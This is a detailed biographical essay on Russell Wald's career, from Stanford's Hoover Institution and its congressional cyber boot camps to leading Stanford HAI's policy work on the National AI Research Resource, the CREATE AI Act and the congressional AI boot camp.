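# Russell Wald's career: from Stanford government affairs to executive director of Stanford HAI

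## Education and first Stanford jobs, to 2020

Russell Wald is the executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), a research, education and policy institute at Stanford University. He joined it in 2020 as its first director of policy. Before that he spent about seven years in other Stanford jobs, mostly at the Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre on the same campus with an office in Washington. In those years he worked more on cybersecurity than on AI, and much of his work was bringing Stanford's experts together with people in the US government.

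Four Stanford academics founded HAI in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, had helped create ImageNet, a database of labelled images that did much to set off modern deep learning. John Etchemendy, a philosopher, had been Stanford's provost, its chief academic officer. James Landay had worked since the 1990s on how people use computers, and his projects included early software for designers. Chris Manning, a computer scientist, worked on how computers process human language.

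Wald has worked at Stanford as staff rather than as a professor. Universities appoint professors to do research and teach, and departments promote them for the work they publish under their own names. Staff manage programmes, raise money and deal with governments. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), which Wald wrote with a law professor, a privacy researcher and a graduate student, describes the authors' backgrounds in its notes. Daniel Ho, the law professor, has a law degree from Yale and a doctorate from Harvard, holds a chair and directs a research lab. Wald's note lists a degree from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a series of government affairs jobs. His work can be hard to trace because universities tend to put professors' names on events and books, and often don't name the staff who worked on them.

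### From Los Angeles to Hoover's Washington office

Wald's degree is in political science and global studies, according to his current Stanford HAI biography, *Russell Wald*. Before Stanford he worked for the Los Angeles World Affairs Council, which hosts talks on foreign policy. His Stanford Law School biography, the fullest for the years before HAI, mentions "numerous roles" at the council but gives no titles.

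Ho and colleagues date Wald's government affairs work for Stanford from 2013. According to Stanford Law School, he led government relations only from 2016, after two posts outside that field, so the 2013 date probably covers all his work at the university.

One of those posts was special assistant to Amy Zegart and Ashton Carter at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Zegart, a political scientist, was co-director of CISAC and a senior fellow at Hoover. She later took a post at HAI. Carter, also a Hoover fellow, was US Secretary of Defense by April 2015, so Wald most likely worked for him before then. Wald's other early post was programme manager for national security affairs at Hoover's Stanford headquarters.

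From 2016 to 2020, Wald led Hoover's government relations from its Washington office, representing it to legislators and officials and connecting them with its experts. His work covered national security, cybersecurity and technology policy. He also headed outreach for the Stanford Cyber Policy Program, which Zegart had founded and which Stanford later expanded into the Cyber Policy Center.

### The Congressional Cyber Boot Camp

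The best-documented project of these years is the Congressional Cyber Boot Camp, a three-day course at Stanford for senior staff of the US Congress. These staff draft bills and brief the members they work for, so they are a good starting point for a university that hopes to inform legislation.

The first camp ran from 18 to 20 August 2014. CISAC's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley* gives the most detailed account. About two dozen staffers from both parties and both chambers attended. Some worked for committees, including the Senate intelligence committee and those on homeland security, appropriations and the judiciary. Others worked for individual members, including Nancy Pelosi, then the House minority leader, and Senator John McCain.

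The staffers heard from 25 speakers. The schedule, which the Hoover Institution published, moved from technical topics to political ones. The first afternoon covered the concept of security, the main threats, and offensive cybersecurity. The second day covered the principles of secure systems, the economics and psychology of security, and domestic and international law. On the third day, the staffers discussed civil liberties and heard from a panel of executives from Microsoft, Visa, Palantir and other firms before visiting Google.

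Jane Holl Lute, who had been deputy secretary of homeland security until the year before, told the staffers that routine upkeep would prevent 80 to 90 per cent of attacks. She meant monitoring the hardware and software on a network, limiting administrators' permissions and patching flaws at once. In other sessions, speakers debated each other. Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution thought it lazy to assume that every security measure reduces liberty. Jennifer Granick, a civil liberties lawyer at Stanford, answered that most professionals in Silicon Valley did not trust the government to police the internet. She reminded the staffers that Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, had told them over dinner that the National Security Agency had hacked his company, which the agency denied.

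The staffers spent the first evening on the crisis exercise, led by Lucas Kello, a scholar of cyber conflict. They had to respond to a cyber emergency, playing officials from the White House and the departments of Homeland Security, State and Defense, and people from private companies.

At the second camp, in August 2015, the organisers gave staffers a new role as employees of a technology company after a major breach, according to CISAC's *Cybersecurity Boot Camp Draws Congressional Staffers to Stanford*. Each group ran a department, such as legal, marketing or engineering. Executives from Intel, Uber and Palo Alto Networks played the company's board and questioned the groups on how they would manage. The 2017 exercise had the same design, with an invented company called Frizzle.

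By 2019 the victim in the exercise was a hospital whose systems attackers had locked. The staffers had to decide whether to pay the ransom while protecting patient data and keeping surgery going. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at CISAC and Hoover who ran the camps with Zegart from the start, was most interested in how people who usually ask the urgent questions behaved when a board put such questions to them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford for the Cyber and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that one participant arrived wholly opposed to paying ransoms and found that the hospital role required the opposite view. A legislative aide learns more from that than from an evening playing a White House official, and the new roles were probably the best change anyone made to the course.

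The camp grew only modestly, from thirty congressional staffers in 2015 to almost three dozen in August 2017, when there was also a waiting list. In May 2016, Zegart and Lin gave a one-day version to dozens of journalists instead of congressional staff, which CISAC described in *No Clear Strategy for U.S. Cybersecurity* (2016). The 2017 subjects included car security and how markets strengthen or weaken cybersecurity, according to Bolkan's *Stanford Hosts Cyber Bootcamp for Congressional Staffers* (2017).

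The August 2019 camp had a new name, the Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp, and a new co-sponsor, HAI, which was then a few months old. In talks there, Li described how sensors in hospitals could remind staff to wash their hands, and Etchemendy worried that AI would shift income from workers to the owners of machines. Wald moved to HAI a year later, and HAI went on to run its own congressional boot camp on AI.

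It is harder to say whether any of this changed legislation. Brett DeWitt, staff director of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, credited the 2014 camp with directly supporting the passage of five cybersecurity bills that December. CISAC published his praise in *Congressional Staffers Headed to Stanford for Cybersecurity Training*, its announcement of the next camp. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*, Zegart gave the example of a lawyer on McCain's staff who attended, after which the senator visited Stanford and consulted its scholars. Lin said that former participants routinely called him for advice and that the camp had led to his seat on a presidential cybersecurity commission.

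All of these people had reason to speak well of the course, and Stanford published all of their remarks. The five bills passed only four months after the first camp, so the camp can hardly have done more than inform people already working on them. The claim about contacts is easier to accept because it is modest and people who spend three days together can be expected to make contacts.

### Who ran the boot camp

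The Hoover Institution (2014) named Zegart and Lin as organisers of the first camp, and they signed its welcome letter. They convened the camp together again in 2017. In 2019 Lin led it with Andrew Grotto, who directed a programme at the new Cyber Policy Center. Stanford's reports on these events don't name Wald. The 2014 schedule and the Hoover Institution's 2015 schedule don't name him either, but both list only speakers and session leaders.

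The Hoover Institution's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), an information sheet on the second camp, lists Wald as the contact for general inquiries. According to the sheet, attendance was free and by invitation only, and the organisers wanted both chambers and both parties represented in each class. Stanford paid for economy flights and meals. Because Congress restricts what its staff may accept, the organisers also had to send out papers for the ethics committees to approve.

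Stanford Law School goes further in its biography of Wald, saying that he "spearheaded" the boot camp as Hoover's programme manager. The National Security Institute at George Mason University uses the same sentence almost word for word in its biography, *Russell Wald*, so the two amount to one source. HAI now goes further still and says that he "co-founded" what it calls Stanford's Congressional Tech Policy Boot Camp. None of the camps from 2014 to 2019 had that name, but HAI presumably means the cyber course, perhaps together with its successors.

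These accounts can mostly be reconciled. Zegart and Lin were the scholars in charge, and a programme manager normally handles invitations, flights, ethics papers and company visits. The 2015 contact line is consistent with that role. "Spearheaded" is a generous but not unreasonable word for such work. "Co-founded" implies a share in the original idea, and HAI is the only source for that. It may well be true, since Wald was at Stanford by 2013, in time for the first camp.

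### Cyber weapons, Carter's visit and the White House summit

Wald also "spearheaded" Hoover's Project on the Strategic Dimensions of Offensive Cyber Operations, according to Stanford Law School. Its subject was how states break into, disrupt or damage an adversary's computer systems for national security. Researchers had written far more about defence, largely because the US government classified nearly everything about its own offensive capabilities. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, recalled that even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was secret in the early 2000s.

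The project's main event was a two-day workshop at Stanford in March 2016. The Cyber Policy Program organised it in consultation with US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and kept it entirely unclassified so that outside scholars could talk with current and former officials. Seven of the papers appeared in a journal issue, followed by a sixteen-chapter book, *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (Lin and Zegart, 2019).

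A recurring problem in the book is that spying and attacking begin in the same way. Lin and Zegart (2018) explain in *Introduction* that a country that finds an intruder in its network cannot tell whether the intruder has come to read files or to prepare an attack. If the network controls nuclear weapons and the country finds the intruder during a crisis, it may conclude that a first strike is coming.

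Lin and Zegart (2017), in *Introduction to the special issue on strategic dimensions of offensive cyber operations*, call themselves the organisers of the workshop and do not mention Wald. The omission is weak evidence against his involvement, since they thank only the journal's editors, but it leaves his biographies as the only evidence of his role in the project.

On 23 April 2015 Carter, by then Secretary of Defense, released the Pentagon's new cyber strategy in a lecture at Stanford's business school. He said one of the department's missions was to give the president offensive cyber options. According to Stanford Law School, Wald led the university's official programme for the visit, which would have put him in charge of hosting his former boss.

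The other event was the White House Summit on Cybersecurity and Consumer Protection, where President Barack Obama signed an executive order to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats. Wald's biographies describe his part in it as "a supporting role", a modest claim that makes the summit the easiest of his credits to believe. Hoover's information sheet for the 2015 boot camp confirms that both Obama and Carter came, but not what Wald did for either visit.

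### Outside affiliations

By October 2021 Wald had three affiliations outside Stanford. He was a visiting fellow at George Mason's National Security Institute, a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations and a partner in the Truman National Security Project. The Council is a New York think tank and membership organisation whose term members join for a fixed period. The Truman Project is a network of more than 2,500 veterans, scholars, officials and others who work on national security.

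Only the George Mason fellowship is clearly current. HAI's biography now lists Wald as a former term member of the Council and omits the Truman Project. He may have left the project, or the biography may just be shorter.

Jamil Jaffer, the founder of the George Mason institute, attended the first boot camp in 2014 as Republican chief counsel to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. He told CISAC that Stanford had brought together people from Washington who would not normally talk to each other. He was also a visiting fellow at Hoover from 2016 to 2019, according to his biography from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. Wald was running Hoover's government relations in those years, so the two men had at least two chances to meet before or during Wald's fellowship at Jaffer's institute.

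## First director of policy: the campaign for a National AI Research Resource

Wald left Hoover for HAI in 2020. As director of policy, he led the team that dealt with governments and civil society organisations, according to Ho and colleagues, so the job resembled his old one with AI in place of cybersecurity. HAI's policy work was still small. Its 2020 annual report lists $153,212 in spending on policy programmes and research dissemination, about 2 per cent of the total, and five times as much on workshops and events.

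Wald's main project at HAI was a campaign for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme to give academic researchers computing power and data for AI. HAI at first called it the National Research Cloud. HAI's leaders had started the campaign before Wald came, so the month of his move matters, but it is unclear.

### The proposal, October 2019 to March 2020

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Wald said that Li and Etchemendy, then HAI's co-directors, proposed a public cloud for researchers in October 2019. He said they began asking other universities later that year what computing they needed.

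They published the proposal on 28 March 2020 in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They argued that advanced AI research needs large datasets and a great deal of processing power, known as compute. A few companies could afford the compute, and industry or government held most of the data. Google had used nearly $1.5 million of compute to train a single chatbot, Meena. Li and Etchemendy asked the government to set up a task force of academics, officials and companies to plan a shared resource.

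The presidents and provosts of 22 universities, including Stanford, signed a joint letter in support. Ho and colleagues write that HAI published the letter in March 2020, but Li and Etchemendy wrote at the time that they were holding it back because university leaders were busy with the pandemic. Their account is probably more accurate. Either way, Li and Etchemendy had the signatures by the end of March.

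The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, included the idea in its first recommendations the same month. The commission's chair, former Google head Eric Schmidt, also sat on HAI's advisory council, so the endorsement was not entirely independent.

### Lobbying for the task force

HAI then had to persuade Congress. Stanford HAI credits Wald with having "helped shepherd" the proposal into legislation. In the disclosures at the front of their white paper, Ho and colleagues write that he built a coalition of academic, civil society and industry groups and lobbied Congress to pass the bill. This is better evidence than the credits in his biographies, because they included it to warn readers of an interest. They do not name the coalition's members or the legislators Wald approached.

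Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in December 2020 as part of the annual defence bill, and it became law on 1 January 2021. The act created a task force to study and plan the resource, as Li and Etchemendy had asked nine months earlier. The government announced the task force's members, including Li, in June 2021.

Li and Etchemendy therefore came up with the idea and made the first approaches to universities, as Wald has always said. Wald built the coalition and lobbied for the act, though Stanford also lobbied for it as an institution.

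### The practicum

In early 2021 Wald, Ho and Jennifer King, HAI's privacy and data policy fellow, began teaching a course called "Creating a National Research Cloud". It was a policy practicum, a Stanford Law School course in which students research a real policy question for a client. HAI was the client and commissioned the resulting white paper. Christopher Wan, a law and business student, was the teaching assistant and became the paper's fourth author.

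In the two-quarter course, students of law, business, economics, engineering and computer science worked in small teams on topics such as privacy, cybersecurity and the systems other countries had already built. They heard from people who ran or used such systems, including Suzanne Talon of Compute Canada, which provides computing to Canadian academics. In August the authors presented their ideas at a feedback session with congressional staff, companies, think tanks and some of the proposal's critics. They then submitted the finished paper to the task force, which had asked for public comments.

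Wald described the aim in Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021). He said that after winning over Congress, the team wanted to put "intellectual rigor and design" behind the idea and make the task force's job easier. It is awkward for a university to lobby for an idea before studying it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they start from the act's premise that the country needs to widen access to compute and data to keep its lead in AI. Their paper is more useful as a design for the resource than as a test of whether anyone should build it.

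A chapter that Wald helped write does argue for the premise. In 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to go into universities as into industry. Ten years later two-thirds went into industry and fewer than a quarter into universities. OpenAI listed 15 well-known AI breakthroughs between 2012 and 2018, of which companies produced 11, including all eight from 2015 onwards. The figures show a real shift, but compute is only part of the cause. Companies also pay far more than universities, as the authors acknowledge, and a research cloud would not change that.

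Wald also contributed to the chapters on computing, research ethics and cybersecurity, the last of which had been his subject at Hoover. He is not listed as a contributor to the chapters on data access, privacy law or intellectual property.

### Who would get access, and to what

Ho and colleagues wanted to open the resource to every principal investigator at a US college or university. A principal investigator is a researcher, usually a professor, whom the university allows to lead funded projects. Students would get access through a professor's project. Ho and colleagues decided against admitting only AI specialists, because those specialists are few and mostly work at universities that already have good computing. They also left out companies, because they saw no practical way to decide which of the more than 31 million small businesses in the United States were doing research.

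Everyone eligible would get a basic amount of compute without competing for it, and those who needed more would apply. This was largely meant to reduce administrative work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of computer science research, needs nearly 240,000 reviews a year to award its grants. Compute Canada, which already used the two-level system, had assessed about 650 applications for extra compute in five months with 80 volunteer reviewers.

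Government data would come in tiers based on sensitivity. Researchers could use public datasets by default and would apply for more sensitive data project by project. The plan was to begin with low-risk data such as satellite images and leave tax and veterans' records for later. Its main precedent was Landsat, a government satellite programme that charged about $600 an image until 2008. After the government made the images free, they produced an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year in economic benefits.

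Privacy law was the main obstacle. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share personal records with each other, and the government has deliberately kept no central store of them. Ho and colleagues therefore advised against making the resource a federal agency. They also proposed that agencies release only data that does not identify individuals. To give agencies a reason to contribute, they suggested letting agency staff use the compute.

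They were cautious on ethics. Nobody would review research in advance if it used only the basic allowance, but a panel could withdraw access after a serious violation. Researchers who wanted more compute or restricted data would have to write a statement of the ethical risks. King's reasons were that standards for AI ethics were still vague and that a political appointee might end up judging research on a contested subject. That is a reasonable worry about a government programme, but under this proposal most projects would start with no ethical check beyond what their universities already required.

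### Renting or owning the machines

The biggest choice was between renting compute from commercial cloud companies and building public machines. Ho and colleagues compared the cost of Amazon's cloud service with that of Summit, a supercomputer that IBM built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory for $200 million. They assumed five years of constant use on similar hardware and a 10 per cent discount that one large university had negotiated with Amazon.

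On those assumptions, renting cost 7.5 times as much as owning, or about 8.3 times as much without the 10 per cent discount. Amazon would have to cut its standard price by about 88 per cent for the two options to cost the same.

Constant use favours owning a supercomputer, because it costs nearly as much idle as busy, while a cloud customer pays only for the time used. Assuming that demand would vary widely lowered the ratio to 2.8. Earlier comparisons collected in the paper point the same way.

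| Comparison | Cost of renting, as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|
| Purdue University, five years | 2.7 (Amazon), 3.2 (Microsoft), 5.5 (Google) |
| Indiana University, three years' rental | 2.5 ($24.9 million against $10.1 million) |
| Virginia Tech, five years | 8.8 ($136.3 million against $15.5 million) |
| Compute Canada | 4 to 10, and 40 for long-term storage |
| Ho and colleagues, constant use | 7.5 |
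| Ho and colleagues, fluctuating use | 2.8 |

The exact multiple is uncertain. The federal government might negotiate a larger discount than a university could, and the figure for Summit may omit some running costs. But the estimate mostly leaves out storage, and government security rules tend to make cloud services more expensive. Owning would very probably still be cheaper for a heavily used resource.

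The authors nonetheless recommended both paying for commercial cloud time at once and running a pilot of publicly owned machines in the meantime. They wanted to start with the cloud because a new supercomputer takes about two years to build once the government has chosen a contractor, the Department of Energy has usually replaced its machines after about seven years, and researchers were used to the cloud companies' software.

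This differed from what HAI's leaders had been saying. In January 2021 Etchemendy had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. Nine months later a paper that HAI had commissioned recommended trying public machines, so the practicum evidently did more than write up the institute's existing position.

### The objection from AI Now and Data & Society

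Etchemendy's remark reached the task force anyway. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research groups that study the social effects of technology, quoted it as evidence against the proposal in a joint comment on 1 October 2021, a few days before HAI announced the white paper. They urged the task force to reconsider the whole idea.

The two groups attributed recent progress in AI to compute and data that a handful of companies controlled. They argued that nobody else could build an adequate resource in the near future, because the companies also owned the software and tools used for AI research. A public resource would therefore have to rent from the companies, and public money would extend their infrastructure and make them harder to regulate, in the name of democratising AI. The groups wanted the money to go instead to scholarships, neglected fields of research and public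 oversight of AI. They added that much of the most valuable work on AI came from law, history, anthropology and community groups, and needed no large computers.

Ho, King and Wald replied that November in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill. They wrote that power over AI research was already concentrated in private companies and that doing nothing would concentrate it further. They argued that a research cloud would let more people build and audit AI systems, including scholars in the social sciences and humanities. Critics from the other side wanted the government to buy commercial cloud time instead of building its own machines. The three answered them by citing the savings from public machines.

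The cloud companies Google and IBM argued in response, in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, that no company would have a monopoly if the resource used several providers. That addresses the concern about a single dominant supplier, but AI Now and Data & Society were worried about the big companies as a group.

Ho, King and Wald's reply is also only a partial answer, because the resource would probably both give academics better access to AI and give Amazon, Google and Microsoft a large new customer. Ho and colleagues are franker on this point in the white paper than in the article. They concede that the resource would not stop power from centralising in the technology industry and is no substitute for antitrust law. They also disclose that HAI receives money and cloud credits from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, though they say that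 donors had no part in the paper.

In April 2024, after the government had launched a pilot, AI Now's co-executive director Sarah Myers West was still sceptical of the project's aims, according to Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

### The task force's plan and the pilot

The task force published interim findings in 2022. Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) said that a large majority of them "aligned very closely" with the white paper, including those on the tiers of data access and the choice of an organisation to run the resource. HAI was judging its own influence, and some of the agreement may have come from Li, who was on the task force, rather than from the white paper.

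The final report followed in early 2023. It proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's campaign page, *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. That is an average of over $430 million a year.

The NSF started a two-year pilot in January 2024, with computing power, data, software and training from federal agencies and companies. The NSF says that by September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private-sector partners. So AI Now and Data & Society were right that the resource would rely on the technology industry, but a programme of this size can hardly have had much effect on those companies' power.

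The pilot was due to end in January 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that it is now becoming permanent. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026). The San Diego center will run it with a similar centre at the University of Texas at Austin. The operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply compute and data, run the website through which researchers get access, and train users.

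Two public universities will thus manage the resource, which should reassure some of its critics. But the award comes to $7 million a year and pays for coordination rather than a new national supply of machines. The white paper proposed giving every principal investigator in the country compute by default. Compute Canada was already serving about 16,000 researchers when Ho and colleagues studied it, and 800 projects in more than two and a half years is far short of that.

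### The CREATE AI Act

The NAIRR still has no law of its own. On 28 July 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill for one in both chambers of Congress, called the Creating Resources for Every American to Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act.

Wald argued for the bill ten days later in Stanford HAI's *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023). Companies think about short-term profit, he wrote, and academics with longer horizons were "being completely shut out". He cited HAI's annual AI Index, which counted 32 AI breakthroughs from industry in 2022 and three from universities. The gap was wide, though "completely" was an exaggeration, since universities still produced some breakthroughs. According to Wald, the bill would also open the resource to startups, which the white paper had left out.

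The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024 along with eight others on AI, Axios (2024) reported. In Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024), published that November, Wald explained that both versions had come out of committee, but Congress had only weeks left, so supporters would have to attach the bill to a larger one that Congress was bound to pass. Congress had passed the task force act that way in December 2020. Wald called the bill "low-hanging fruit" and said he was optimistic. If it failed, he said, supporters would go "back to the drawing board" and need new sponsors, because some of its champions were leaving Congress.

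The earlier CREATE AI Act failed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new House version in March 2025, and the Science Committee approved an amended text by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). A Senate version came only in April 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

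Wald was right that the bill had broad support, since a unanimous committee vote is rare for anything important, but he was too hopeful about what such support achieves. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. If Congress does not pass the CREATE AI Act before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

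## Building HAI's policy programme, 2020 to 2023

While Wald campaigned for the NAIRR, HAI's policy work grew into a programme with its own researchers, and his title changed to match. He was still director of policy in May 2022, according to a white paper he helped write, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022). That August, Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) listed him as "HAI policy director". By February 2023, when he and Jennifer King wrote an article for the news site Semafor, he was managing director for policy and society.

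The change of title therefore came between mid-August 2022 and February 2023. Later biographies give the dates "2020 - 2022", which would fit a change in late 2022, but their wording is unclear. Press reports are a poor guide to the date. The Washington Examiner's *Dozens of congressional staffers descend on Stanford for AI boot camp* still called him director of policy in the summer of 2023, although he had signed a congressional travel form as managing director that June.

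Stanford HAI (2023) later credited Wald with establishing its "policy and society initiative" and with working with policymakers at state, national and international levels. Daniel Zhang, who had managed the AI Index, ran the research side, overseeing policy briefs, white papers, workshops and replies to government requests for information. By late 2023 he was senior manager for policy initiatives, and Caroline Meinhardt managed policy research. King covered privacy and data. The policy fellows included Marietje Schaake, who had spent ten years in the European Parliament, and Rohini Kosoglu, who had been domestic policy adviser to the US vice president. Daniel Ho and his lab, the RegLab, worked on many of the publications.

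Wald's name usually comes well down the list of authors. He is fourth of eight on the May 2022 white paper and eighth of nine on the team's 2023 analysis of a White House order. He probably contributed more as head of the team than as a writer.

### A research institute for allied countries

The May 2022 white paper proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which the United States and its allies would fund and run together. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had also endorsed the NAIRR. In March 2021 the commission recommended that Congress authorise and fund such an institute and that the NSF lead the work. Christie Lawrence, the paper's second author, had worked on that recommendation there. Like the NAIRR white paper, the paper is therefore mostly a design for an idea its authors already supported.

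Zhang and colleagues believed that AI research needed more computing power, data and skilled people than many countries could supply alone, and that governments that shared democratic values had no common place to do technical work. They also wanted to show that technology built to protect privacy could be as powerful and profitable as technology built for surveillance.

Their best evidence for working across borders is a Georgetown University study of research from ten countries and regions between 2010 and 2019. Papers with authors from several countries were more likely to be highly cited, and those with authors from four or more countries were the most likely. But strong researchers may find foreign partners more easily, so the study does not show that a new institute would improve anyone's work.

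The institute would have a laboratory at an American university, perhaps with satellite centres, and would run conferences, residencies and fellowships. The NSF would fund it through a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the agency stays involved in the work, and would coordinate with the State Department. Membership would be open to "like-minded" governments, which would contribute money and negotiate a founding agreement on governance, values, research security and what to study. If the institute did well, the US government could later turn it into a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs for the government.

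The main difficulty is giving allies a reason to pay for the institute. It would be on American soil with an American agency as its main backer, and Zhang and colleagues list stronger US leadership among its benefits. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, as proof that countries can share research costs. But physicists from many countries need to use CERN's particle collider, which cost an estimated $4.75 billion. Zhang and colleagues proposed nothing on that scale, so an ally might reasonably prefer to spend the money at home.

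No government appears to have taken up the proposal. Wald's biography in the booklet for HAI's 2026 boot camp lists the paper but no institute that resulted from it.

### The Congressional Boot Camp on AI

The team's best-known project is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, a three-day course at Stanford for congressional staff. It grew out of the Cyber Boot Camp that Wald had worked on at Hoover. In the booklet for the first AI course, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Etchemendy and Li thanked Amy Zegart, Herb Lin and Wald for founding the Cyber Boot Camp in 2014. This supports the claim in Wald's current biography that he co-founded it. The credit comes from HAI, Wald's employer, but Zegart spoke at the 2022 camp and could easily have objected.

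HAI has given two starting dates for the AI camp. In August 2022 it described that month's course as Stanford's first congressional boot camp solely on AI. A year later it said it had launched the camp in 2019 with 24 people (Stanford HAI, 2023). The 2019 event was the Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp, which HAI only co-sponsored, so 2022 is the better date.

The camp has stayed small. HAI reported 25 staffers in one account of the 2022 camp and 26 in another, then 28 in 2023. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* counted 24 in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, based on participant lists in travel disclosures, with the two parties almost equal each year. Some people on those lists may have dropped out.

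Hundreds of staffers applied for places at the boot camp in 2023, 40 per cent more than the year before. In VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, Wald said he wanted staffers from both parties and a range of offices, because AI would affect health care and labour as well as the work of the technology committees. He refused to hold the course in Washington, where a sick child or a busy day would draw people away. Participants did not have to build a model, an exercise he considered counterproductive for this audience.

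The 2022 course began with how AI works, then covered jobs, deepfakes, China, climate, schools and medicine. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, told the staffers that for every dollar a company spends on technology, it needs another nine or ten for reorganisation and training. Ho described how US Customs and Border Protection gave up an iris scanner after the contractor refused to explain its flaws. In 2023 the organisers added a three-hour crisis exercise, in which the staffers acted as the National Security Council and had to decide how to use AI in a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait.

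Wald signed the invitations and the ethics forms, while Zhang and a graduate student, Sara Shah, handled the arrangements. The forms, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2023), put the cost of travel, hotel and meals at about $1,850 a person, or roughly $52,000 for 28 people. HAI could not pay for taxis to the airport in Washington because the 72-hour limit on such trips would then have started too early, and the programme filled all 72 hours.

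There is little evidence that the camp has affected legislation. Wald told VentureBeat that one participant in the 2019 camp had become US Trade Representative, and HAI said that others had taken senior posts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office. But ambitious congressional staff often get such jobs anyway, and the future trade representative had attended the older, mixed course. Other universities have since imitated the camp. Johns Hopkins and Princeton both ran AI sessions for congressional staff in summer 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

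The most recent camp ran from 10 to 12 August 2026. Its booklet, Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has biographies of 24 staffers. The camp had new sessions on chips, energy supply, robotics and AI agents, and a visit to SLAC, a national physics laboratory. The agenda has no crisis exercise, though the exercises were among the best parts of the earlier camps. Wald moderated the main dinner, where the speakers were Li, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

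### Industry at the boot camp

Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post* attended part of the 2023 camp and called it "inextricably tied to industry" in a report quoted in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). She noted that Li had worked at Google and sat on Twitter's board, that a Google executive gave one of the talks, and that people from Meta and Anthropic spoke in the final session. HAI's donors included Reid Hoffman, whose company Inflection AI had just released a chatbot.

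According to *Stanford hosts an intensive AI boot camp for congressional staffers*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, argued that understanding the dangers of AI means hearing from the people it harms, and that civil society groups have far less money to make their case to Congress.

Wald answered that his division took no corporate funding. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI* reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid most of the camp's costs. The House forms list Stanford as the sole sponsor, which would be consistent with a general grant to HAI's policy work. Wald also told VentureBeat that companies such as Microsoft ultimately want to sell products, whereas Stanford could offer professors from many fields. He said the aim was to help staffers think critically, not to tell them what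 to do.

This is a good answer about who paid for the course, but Tiku's point was also about who spoke at it. Professors with industry ties are common in this field. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that 15 of the 22 academics at a different congressional event on AI had links to big technology companies. But the 2023 camp included sessions on digital addiction and the misuse of personal data, topics no company would have chosen to promote itself. Hearing from executives is also useful to people who may have to regulate them, and the executive panel was one of the few sessions that HAI opened to the press.

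HAI also has its own interest in research funding. In the 2026 welcome letter, Wald, Li and James Landay argued that US leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research. The staffers that year included an aide to Jay Obernolte, who had introduced the CREATE AI Act, and staff from both chambers' appropriations committees. Universities may well deserve the money, but they are not neutral about it, and Wald's answer about corporate funding does not address that.

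### The Semafor article on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Wald and King responded in Semafor the following February. They wrote that the technology was already disrupting institutions such as schools, and that its arrival was a triumph for the largest companies. As in the NAIRR campaign, they argued that universities could not compete.

They thought the federal government had made a start by restricting rival countries' access to advanced chips and publishing an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force. They warned that if the government did no more, the country would be unprepared for AI-generated misinformation and would depend on other nations that might not share its values. They asked Congress to create the NAIRR and fund it at the level the federal task force had recommended.

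More compute would help academics study systems like ChatGPT and perhaps build alternatives, but it would not settle how schools should handle students' essays or stop people from spreading false stories. Wald and King called on the government to "govern and invest", yet their only detailed proposal was for investment.

### Tracking the White House order

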